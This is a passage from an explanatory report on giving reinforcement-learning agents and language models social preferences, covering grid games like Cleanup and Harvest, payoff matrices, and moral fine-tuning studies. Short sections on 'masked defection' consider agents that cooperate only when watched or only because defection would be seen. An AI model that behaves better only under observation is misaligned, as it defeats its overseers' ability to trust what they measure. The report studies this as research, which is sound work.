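At x = 0.8, inequity-averse players average 2.4 points and selfish players 3.4 when preferences are hidden. When preferences are visible, the averages are 2.6 and 1. Inequity-averse players then do better, but only if their preferences are hard to fake, because a selfish player who passes for inequity-averse gets 4 points instead of 1 from meeting an inequity-averse player. Visibility also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, since two inequity-averse players who recognise each other can still both keep.

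### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

Changing one agent's preferences can help more if the material game is already a stag hunt, because its partner then has a selfish reason to cooperate when it does. Peysakhovich and Lerer study this case with reinforcement-learning agents that treat one another as part of the environment. A selfish agent learns only from its own reward, while a "prosocial" one learns from an equal mix of its own reward and its partner's, so it ranks outcomes the same way as an altruist with w = 1.

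In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simplest game, each player gets 2 points if both hunt, and a player who forages always gets 1. If a player who hunts alone loses 2 points, a selfish agent should hunt only when it is at least 75% sure that its partner will. For a prosocial agent the threshold is 37.5%, because it also counts the partner's loss if it forages while the partner hunts. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that greater concern for the partner always enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting in such games, and that learning leads to joint hunting if just one agent has enough of this concern. In their simulations of this game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success.

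Larger groups were harder to influence. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, where everyone plays only with the agent at the centre, making that central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. A single prosocial agent had little effect when all five played with one another. In another game, five agents each chose how much costly effort to put into a project whose success depended on the lowest effort any of them made. They coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the return on effort was high.

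Other experiments used grid games in which agents have to discover what cooperation is. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2. One prosocial agent helped here, since agents moving at random often stumble on mature plants and a partner can easily learn to wait. In the grid version of the stag hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases whichever agent is nearer, so early in training that agent tends to run into it alone and lose points. Even a prosocial agent then learns to stay away, so the agents rarely hunt together and have little chance to learn from the rewards of doing so.

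All of this depends on the partner's own score giving it a reason to cooperate. In the running game, a selfish Rose has no such reason, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. They add that an agent does better to stay selfish if its partner adapts too slowly.

Wang and colleagues object that, in practice, prosocial rewards require someone who can set every agent's reward. They instead leave the agents selfish and let each one give away some of its reward when it moves. In a stag hunt, a gift can reduce a partner's loss from hunting alone, so agents take that risk more often while they are learning. Gifting made joint hunting more likely in their stag hunts, where a lone hunter lost 2, 6 or 10 points. In a one-shot game, giving nothing always earns the giver more, so no gifts remain at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also prove that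 gifting adds no pure-strategy equilibria to such a game. Gifting can therefore help agents reach a cooperative equilibrium that already exists, but it can't create one in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Learning against a selfish partner

When a game is repeated, a lone agent with social preferences can make its cooperation depend on what its partner did before. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of learners in a repeated donation game, where a player can give up some points to give the other player more. The running game in this report is also a donation game, in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other 3, and every player gets 1 extra point.

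Each learner has a strategy that sets its chance of cooperating after each possible result of the last round. From time to time, it considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner switches if the new strategy would raise its own payoff. The other kind of learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff and reduce the gap between the two players' payoffs. It mostly pursues the total when the payoffs are close, and puts more weight on reducing the gap as the gap widens.

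With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When McAvoy and colleagues replaced one selfish learner in each pair with the fairness-and-efficiency learner, most pairs cooperated. They also started some pairs from constant defection, which two selfish learners never escaped. The fairness-and-efficiency learner began to cooperate occasionally because payoffs were equal but their total was low. Once its cooperation depended on the partner's behavior in the right way, cooperating became the selfish partner's best reply.

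Neither aim worked alone. A learner that cared only about the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected. One that cared only about equality reached equal but low payoffs. In repeated stag hunts, even two learners with both aims sometimes settled on mutual defection, which gives them equal payoffs and which neither can improve on alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with rules that earned more becoming more common. In the same donation game, selfish learning won when payoffs were compared after fewer than about 20 learning steps. When they were compared after more than about 60 steps, the other rule won, even if it started out rare. In between, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over. Someone who picks agents by their early scores could therefore discard the ones that would later have earned most. Selfish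 learning could also survive when payoffs were compared after many steps in some games where selfish pairs reach a high total payoff, such as snowdrift games in which taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation.

A concern for fairness can also hinder cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. People would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whether the program was "extortionate" or "generous", but doing so would have left them far behind only the extortionate one. They cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% of the time against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were facing a computer. This fits a dislike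 of earning less than another person better than it fits purely selfish learning.

### Which preferences survive selection

Economists have studied a similar competition between preferences using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine how people act but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, credit Güth and Yaari with a particularly influential version from 1992. In that two-player game, each player knew the other's preferences, and reciprocity was stable, meaning roughly that a small number of newcomers with a different preference couldn't earn more.

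Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, show that a stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium, in which a player would lose by deviating alone, is stable. Mutual defection is therefore the only stable outcome of the running game when preferences are hidden. It is also stable in a material stag hunt, even though selfish players could do better there.

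As the table of payoffs above shows, a few players who cooperate only with their own kind can earn more than a selfish majority if they recognise one another, but they lose that advantage when preferences are hidden. Alger and Weibull conclude that selection favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. As in their earlier model, selection favours *homo moralis* when players tend to meet others like themselves.

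Even under the conditions that favour selfishness, selection does not eliminate inequity aversion among players stuck in mutual defection, because they behave exactly like selfish players and earn the same 1 point. A population can therefore look entirely selfish even though many of its members would cooperate if they trusted one another.

How clearly players can see each other's preferences also affects whether an equilibrium is stable. Dekel and colleagues found that strict equilibria can become unstable even if players only rarely receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replies that when the signal reveals almost nothing, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal.

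Visible preferences do not always favour kindness either. Alger and Weibull discuss a snowdrift-type game in which two aggressive players get −1 each and two peaceful players get 2 each. When an aggressive player meets a peaceful one, the aggressive player gets 4 and the peaceful one gets 0. Two selfish players are each aggressive two thirds of the time and average 0.67 points. A player visibly committed to aggression does much better at first, because selfish opponents give way. Such players spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, and by then everyone averages only about 0.15 points.

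Most of these results concern one game at a time. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, object that a trait can flourish in such a model just as a rare virus that would have no chance in a natural ecosystem can flourish in a monoculture. The objection applies to social preferences generally, because their effects vary so much from one payoff matrix to another. The results may also depend on how much effort decisions take. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that concern for others can be stable again once a model penalizes agents for using complicated strategies.

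## Reinforcement-learning agents given social rewards

Unlike Bill and Rose, agents in most reinforcement-learning experiments on cooperation have neither a choice of just two actions nor a payoff table. In Cleanup, a game that several of the studies below use, agents walk around a grid and get 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in a nearby river, and apples stop growing once there is too much of it. An agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the apples to do so and earns no points for cleaning. Cooperation in this game is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every observation, rather than a single action. An agent with a cooperative policy regularly leaves the apples to clean the river.

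Researchers give reinforcement-learning agents social preferences by adding a term to the reward at each step, usually one that depends on what the other agents have earned. In a grid game, it is hard to tell whether this term has changed the game, because the payoffs T, R, P and S are not specified and have to be measured. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi avoid this difficulty in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by giving moral rewards to agents that play matrix games, where the payoffs are specified.

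### Recovering the payoff matrix

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained selfish agents in a game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples, and either can remove the other for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removals were long. The researchers used these aggressive policies as the defectors, and policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperators.

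The policies then played each other for whole episodes, and their scores were averaged. Two cooperators' scores estimate R, two defectors' scores estimate P, and a mixed pair's scores estimate T and S. Among the versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas, most were prisoner's dilemmas. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves get more for catching prey together. Depending on the settings, it produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games.

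A matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a Schelling diagram. It plots one line for what an agent earns by cooperating and another for what it earns by defecting, against the number of other agents who cooperate. In the running example, the cooperation line goes from 0 to 3 and the defection line from 1 to 4, so defecting always earns more. Hughes and colleagues produced the cooperating and defecting policies by restricting some agents during training. In Cleanup, for example, they made free riders by removing some agents' ability to clean. *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent test suite, still uses these diagrams.

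A researcher can test whether a social term changes the game by replaying the same matches and adding up the training reward instead of the game score. Applying the social formula to the final scores is not enough. Suppose Bill eats an apple on one step and Rose eats one on the next. Their totals are equal, but if the formula compares their rewards at every step, Bill loses reward on the first step for being ahead and on the second for being behind.

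The recovered matrix covers only the policies that the researcher labeled cooperative or defecting, and some third policy might do better than both. It also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found that a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, although both games can have the matrix of a prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, aiming at a rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. So if agents cooperate more after a designer adds a social reward, the reward may have changed what is best for them, or it may have helped them find a policy that was already worth learning.

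### Rewards that cannot change the game

Potential-based reward shaping can only do the second of these. The designer assigns each state of the game a number, called its potential. At each step the agent receives an added reward equal to the discount factor times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential.

Suppose the potential is 5 beside the river and 0 in the orchard. Without discounting, an agent gets 5 points for walking to the river and loses 5 for walking back. This gives an untrained agent an immediate reason to visit the river, where it may discover that cleaning makes apples grow. But over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. If the designer sets the last potential to zero, this total is the same however the agent plays, so the extra rewards can't make cleaning worthwhile if it wasn't already.

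*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that adding potential-based rewards leaves the Nash equilibria of a multi-player game unchanged. It also proves that an added reward of any other form can change the equilibria in some game, though not necessarily in the one being studied. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the equilibria stay the same even if the potentials change during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this result to reward agents with contribution scores that keep changing.

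By the theorem, an added reward that is potential-based can't have changed the game, however much cooperation rises. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can still make a group perform better or worse without altering its equilibria. In a stag hunt, for instance, shaping might increase cooperation by leading agents to the equilibrium where they all hunt stag instead of the one where they all hunt hare.

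If the reward is not potential-based, the researcher still has to work out what it does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of replacing each player's reward in a prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both rewards. This is altruism with w = 1, and it makes cooperation dominant in the running game. It can also make learning easier, because games with a common reward belong to a class where a standard method in which each agent learns separately converges to an equilibrium.

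A penalty for inequality also fails the test. Suppose Bill gets ahead of Rose and she later catches up. With a potential-based reward, Bill would lose some reward when the gap opened and get it back when the gap closed. With inequity aversion, he loses reward at every step the gap lasts and gets none of it back. Inequity aversion can therefore change the game, but it may also make learning easier. A useful control would give agents similar guidance in potential-based form. If they still cooperated, easier learning would be enough to explain the cooperation. None of the experiments below includes this control.

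### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to games with many steps. Agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals of their rewards, in which older rewards count less. They call the dislike of being ahead (β) guilt and the dislike of being behind (α) envy.

An agent that gets ahead is penalized at every step until its lead fades. If the totals keep 90% of their value from one step to the next, eating one apple more than everyone else brings a total penalty of about ten times β. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a β of 0.05 and an α of 5. A β of 0.05 is far too low to change the running game, where the threshold is 1/4, but here it could reduce an agent's reward by half a point for every apple. The thresholds for one-shot games therefore can't be carried over to weights that apply at each step.

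They tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back once a patch is bare. This Harvest has different rules from Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-agent game of the same name. In both Cleanup and Harvest, an agent can fine another 50 points by giving up 1 point of its own. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

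Guilt worked well in Cleanup, but only when most of the group was guilty. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river and the group earned a large total reward. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many. The group lost much of its reward to these fines.

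Envy only makes cooperation riskier in the one-shot game, but it helps in Harvest because an envious agent can punish others. The other four agents still have selfish rewards, and they show restraint because they are fined.

To find out why the social rewards worked, Hughes and colleagues delayed them. With the delay, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. A late penalty still counts towards an agent's total reward, but the agent has more trouble connecting it with the action that caused it. The result suggests that much of the benefit came from easier learning. Overharvesting does its damage slowly, and Hughes and colleagues call an immediate penalty an "early warning system".

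Hughes and colleagues also argue that guilt changes the payoffs, at least in the short term. In their supplement, they consider a large group in which defectors earn more than cooperators and cooperation has not yet had time to benefit anyone. Guilt reduces the defectors' advantage by β times the share of the group that cooperates. Cooperators earn more only if this product exceeds 1, which requires a β above 1, outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt consider plausible for people. A per-step β of 0.05 could add up to this much only if a defector's lead counted for more than 20 steps. The argument shows that guilt can change the short-term game, but Hughes and colleagues did not measure a Schelling diagram with the social reward included.

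A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the reward changed which action was best. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it, while guilty agents did, even though it could only reduce their own score. Pressing has no delayed benefit, so the guilt reward can't have worked by making one easier to learn. But the other agent had no decision to make, so the experiment tested generosity and doesn't show that guilt turned Cleanup into a coordination game.

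### Choosing a share

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how rewards are divided between itself and the others. They represent the division as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others on average, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target.

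In the running game, the angle is 45° for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, 0° for a lone defector and 90° for a lone cooperator. If the penalty has a large enough weight, a target of 45° produces a stag hunt, because neither mutual outcome is penalized, and a target of 90° makes cooperation dominant. With the angle in radians, the weight must exceed 4/π (about 1.27) in both cases.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play either Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the average total return, with a measure of equality in brackets that is 1 when all agents earn the same.

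| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup. One would expect this if their target had turned the game into a stag hunt and they had settled on the bad equilibrium, where everyone earns equally little. But the weight on that target may also have been too low to matter, since McKee and colleagues chose it by testing only altruistic populations.

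When every agent was an altruist, a few of them collected most of the reward while the rest worked for them. Even if every agent prefers that others get the apples, some agent still has to eat them. Mixed populations shared the work more evenly and had higher median returns than uniform populations (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but their comparison does not fully isolate its effect. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the altruists in average target as well as variety. Mixed populations with a high average target did somewhat better in HarvestPatch when their targets were more varied. The corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

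Differences between agents in the same population are more informative about incentives. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets left more endangered apples uneaten and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to start cleaning while apples were still in view. These agents had all trained with the same partners in the same game, so their rewards probably account for the differences. But the rewards may have changed the agents' best replies or only led them to find useful policies sooner, and McKee and colleagues did not recompute the payoffs to check.

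### Combining altruism with fairness

If altruists split into workers and eaters, a designer might add a preference for equality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use this effective payoff for two agents:

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures selfishness. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted average of the two rewards, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to the total rewards each agent goes on to receive, so two agents who take turns eating apples aren't penalised at every step.

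In Cleanup, they set a to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. These values change the running game's payoffs from 4, 3, 1 and 0 to 0.01, 3, 1 and 0.67, which makes it a stag hunt. If ρ were 1 instead, the payoffs would be 1.2, 3, 1 and 2.8, and cooperation would dominate. So in this matrix, adding fairness to altruism makes mutual defection an equilibrium again.

The agents nevertheless cooperated more with the combined reward. Wei and colleagues trained pairs in a hard version of Cleanup, in which half of all attempts to clean failed, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it tried at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. They ran ten trials with each reward:

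| Reward | Trials in which both cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten trials with the combined reward and in three with inequity aversion.

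Even the selfish pairs had one cleaner in every trial. This suggests two-agent Cleanup may already be closer to snowdrift than to a prisoner's dilemma, since an agent whose partner won't clean does better by cleaning than by going without apples. Wei and colleagues did not measure the payoff matrix, so this is only a guess.

The pairs rewarded with the average of both scores earned 0.18 per step when 0.31 was possible, even though their only objective was to maximise the total. Both agents would have received more reward under the policies the other pairs learned, so at least part of the combined reward's advantage was that it made those policies easier to learn.

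Wei and colleagues varied the two settings separately. Stronger altruism increased cleaning, but reward and work became unequal when a was very low. Lowering ρ divided the cleaning more evenly and left the total about the same. In Harvest, the combined reward produced 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the average of both rewards and 0.43 for inequity aversion, but they ran only one trial of each.

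### When agents start out unequal

All these experiments gave the agents equal opportunities, so a gap in reward was a reasonable sign that someone had defected. Now suppose Bill gets 5 extra points whatever happens. Both players still face a prisoner's dilemma, since the bonus doesn't depend on what either of them does. If both are inequity-averse, with α and β at one half, their effective payoffs are:

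| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 5.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 4.5, −4.5 | 3.5, −1.5 |

Bill is ahead in every outcome, so he always gives to reduce his lead. Rose is always behind, so the same reward that produced a stag hunt between equals gives her more reason to defect by keeping than a selfish player would have. The only equilibrium is for Bill to give and Rose to keep.

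Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found a similar problem in trained agents. In their version of Harvest, five agents got 1.5 points per apple and five got 0.5, and any agent could zap another out of the game for 25 steps. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others. With a target of 45° in McKee and colleagues' formula, the low-reward agents zapped the high-reward ones in particular, which reduced the gap between the two groups.

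These failures probably have different causes. Zapping the leaders looks like an effect of changed incentives, because it is a sensible response to a reward for equality. Standing still doesn't look like such an effect, because eating an apple would have both earned an agent points and narrowed the gap. The penalty for being behind may have been so large and constant that the agents couldn't learn which actions reduced it.

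Demir and colleagues fix this by comparing how well each agent is doing within its own range of rewards. In the example, Bill's payoffs run from 5 to 9 and Rose's from 0 to 4, so mutual cooperation puts each of them three quarters of the way up their range. Neither is ahead any longer, and a strong enough aversion to inequality produces a stag hunt again. The new method also weights the social term separately for each type of agent and lets agents estimate distant agents' rewards from information that nearby agents send.

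With the new rewards, the low-reward agents in Harvest no longer singled out the high-reward ones. The method also worked in Coins, where two agents can collect coins of either colour, but each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. One agent earned three times as much per coin as the other, and selfish agents took every coin they could. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and with the revised version both agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour. Since the method makes three changes at once, the results don't show how much each contributed. Demir and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to confirm that their unequal games were still dilemmas, but they drew the diagrams only for the material payoffs.

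### What these agents could not reveal

None of these experiments could have exposed masked defection. The training program computed the social reward at every step, so taking too many apples always counted. The agents saw only a small picture of the grid, which didn't show whether researchers were measuring the episode, so an agent that would defect when unwatched couldn't tell when it was unwatched.

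A more immediate concern is that agents may cooperate out of fixed habit. McKee and colleagues describe agents trained on shared rewards that keep cleaning, the prosocial task, however much the makeup of their group changes. An agent whose objective favours cleaning only when others also contribute should respond to such changes. An agent that cleans regardless may be an unconditional altruist, or it may have learned cleaning only as a habit.

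The Harvest game with one envious agent comes closest to testing whether agents only hide defection. The four selfish agents see only part of the map, so the envious agent, which fines them, is sometimes out of view. They could have learned to hold back only when it was near. Hughes and colleagues report how many apples the group ate and how long the supply lasted, but not whether the selfish agents ate more when the envious agent was out of view.

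## Language models fine-tuned on moral rewards

The agents in the grid games started untrained, so any cooperation came from the game and its rewards. A language model has already learned from human writing, and its developer has usually also trained it to be a helpful and harmless assistant. It may cooperate before it receives any moral reward, or because of a word in its instructions. To judge what a moral reward adds, we need to know how models behave without one.

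### How models behave without moral rewards

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine language models on MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. Each game had a neutral version and three versions with a moral story. In one story, two companies train competing language models, and each can gain an advantage by using data that violates people's privacy. If neither does, they split the month's new users equally. If only one does, it gets 75% of them. If both do, watchdogs notice and only 60 people sign up, half with each company. In a month that would otherwise bring 100 new users, T, R, P and S are 75, 50, 30 and 25. The other two stories are about reporting earnings honestly to a business partner and making a household cleaner that doesn't harm the environment.

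The models had no explicit goal. They played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected. In half of the set-ups, the run ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The table shows how much each model cooperated, counting partial contributions in the public-goods games, and how closely it matched its opponent's previous move.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral stories | Match with opponent's last move, moral stories |
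|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

These models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the individual scores matter less than the pattern. Every model cooperated more when a story made cooperation the ethical choice. The story may have lowered the effective payoff of defecting, because breaking a contract is worse than picking the second of two options. Alternatively, words such as "contract" and "privacy" may have triggered responses the models learned as assistants, without any weighing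 of outcomes.

The last column gives limited evidence of whether a model responds to its opponent. An agent that always does the same thing scores about 50%, because it matches one of the two opponents every time and the other never. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 76% suggests conditional cooperation, which fits a stag hunt. GPT-4o-mini cooperated the most but scored 53%, so its choices depended little on what the other player did, which is consistent with either unconditional altruism or a habit of cooperating.

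The models probably weren't following a completely fixed habit, though, because all nine cooperated less when a low payoff could end the run. Most also behaved best when honesty benefited a business partner and worst when violating privacy harmed outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated a partner differently from a competitor. If so, their effective payoffs depended on both who the other player was and who got hurt.

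In MoralSim, each player learned the other's action after every round, so the models could not defect unseen. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that would cooperate even if its defection stayed hidden from one that cooperates only because the other player would find out.

### Four rewards for a small model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Tennant and colleagues trained a model on moral rewards. They used Gemma2-2b, a 2024 Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small for a language model even then.

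The model played the running matrix repeatedly. It read a description of the game and the previous moves, then answered with a label that stood for cooperating or defecting. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- the model's own points;
- the utilitarian reward, which is the sum of both players' points;
- the deontological reward, which penalizes defecting against someone who has just cooperated;
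- the model's own points combined with the deontological penalty.

Tennant and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds. The model learned to defect when rewarded for its own points and mostly learned to cooperate with either of the purely moral rewards. In another experiment, they first rewarded the model for its own points and then switched to a moral reward. The model stopped using its selfish strategy, a change they call unlearning.

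Unlearning shows that the reward controls what the model does in this game, and that earlier selfish training need not be permanent. But the result is equally consistent with the model having learned a new objective or a new habit. Cooperating always raises the total in this game's payoff matrix, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" earn exactly the same reward. In 1,000 episodes, the utilitarian model never met a case where defecting would have raised the total.

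The two rules lead to different choices in other games. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four such games without further training: the stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and one they call defective coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, the players do best when both choose the action labelled as defection.

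Some of the moral strategies carried over to the new games, but the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where defection would have raised the players' total score. Suppose Bill and Rose get 4 points each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if they choose differently. If Rose defects, Bill raises the total from 0 to 8 by defecting too. A utilitarian who understood the game would therefore defect, while a model that had learned to cooperate whatever the consequences would still cooperate.

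Swapping the labels of the actions also changed the model's behaviour. If Bill wants both caps to change hands, it shouldn't matter to him whether giving is called "action 1" or "action 2". A model that follows the label has partly learned to produce a particular word, or to pick the option in a particular place, which is even narrower than a habit of cooperating.

These two findings are the best evidence so far that moral fine-tuning can produce a fixed habit. But the model may have come to prefer a higher total and, with only 2 billion parameters, been unable to work out from an unfamiliar table which action would produce it. One could check this by asking the trained model to state the total for each pair of actions before it chooses. If it gets the totals right and still picks the lower one, poor arithmetic isn't the explanation. One could also check whether the model trained on its own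 points still chooses the option that earns it more when that option has a new label. If it doesn't, the problem lies in how this model learns from games, not in the moral reward.

The results provide little evidence about hidden defection. The trained models kept cooperating in tests where no reward followed, but nothing in those tests indicated that the reward was absent.

### Learning from worked answers

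Lu and colleagues used a larger model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Their main game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The model states what it would do when moving first, when responding to cooperation and when responding to defection. Each game is a separate conversation, so the model can't remember earlier games or build a reputation.

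Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o opened with cooperation 97% of the time, returned cooperation 98% of the time and cooperated with a defector 2% of the time. People in an earlier experiment with the same games did so 30%, 31% and 6% of the time. In the neutral version of MoralSim, however, GPT-4o cooperated only 20% of the time. Half of its opponents there always defected, but even if it never cooperated with them, it cooperated with the others only about 40% of the time. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including repetition and the threat of elimination, so neither result is enough to infer a general preference of GPT-4o.

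GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it may follow a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible". The table shows how often GPT-4o and two fine-tuned versions returned cooperation, and how averse to being ahead (β) an otherwise selfish player would have to be to return it.

| T, R, P, S | β needed | Original GPT-4o | Trained on selfish choices | Trained on Kantian choices |
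|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.56 | 90% | 0% | 32% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.31 | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.08 | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.19 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's β from its choices in these and other games and got 0.61. That is above every threshold in the table, so a player with this β would also return cooperation in all six games. The fact that GPT-4o's choices didn't change with the payoffs therefore doesn't prove that it follows a fixed rule. A better test would lower R in the first game from 45 to 35, which raises the threshold to 0.69. A player with a β of 0.61 should then start defecting, while one following a fixed rule should keep returning cooperation.

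A different result does support habit as the explanation. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exact instructions the human subjects had received, it also tended to cooperate with defectors. Inequity aversion can't explain that, since it never favours helping a defector. The wording seems to have changed the rule GPT-4o followed.

Not all language models share this tendency. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models trained to reason before answering, almost never cooperated in the same dilemmas. Just telling GPT-4o that it was selfish, or to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, left its cooperation high and didn't make it respond properly to the payoffs.

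Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on worked answers instead of rewards. They computed the best choices in the sequential dilemma for a selfish player and for *homo moralis* with κ at one half, which gives equal weight to self-interest and to what would happen if everyone did the same. They then trained each version to reproduce 400 answers, each with its own payoffs and a step-by-step calculation. In most of these examples, an altruist or an inequity-averse player would have chosen differently, so general niceness was not enough to match the answers.

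The models had practised writing out the calculation, but the tests limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for it. This made the tests harder, and some failures may be mistakes in arithmetic that the models could not write out.

The Kantian version seems successful in the first game. The pair earns 90 points in total when both players cooperate and 100 when only one defects, so it would be better if everyone answered cooperation with defection. The Kantian version answered cooperation with cooperation 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original GPT-4o. If it had only learned a habit of cooperating, it wouldn't have responded to the payoffs in this way.

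But the evidence comes down to that one game, because the original model already returned cooperation almost every time in the other five. The second game also goes against the formula. For a *homo moralis* with κ at one half who opens with cooperation, returning it is worthwhile only if

2R − (T + S) ≥ q₁ × (T − R),

where q₁ is the probability that the other player opens with cooperation. The left side is what the pair would gain if everyone returned cooperation, and the right side is what the player expects to give up. In the second game, the pair would gain 10 points. The Kantian version put q₁ at 90%, which makes the expected sacrifice 31.5, so it should have defected. It cooperated every time. With the 33% used in its training examples, the sacrifice is 11.55, so the formula still favours defection, though only just.

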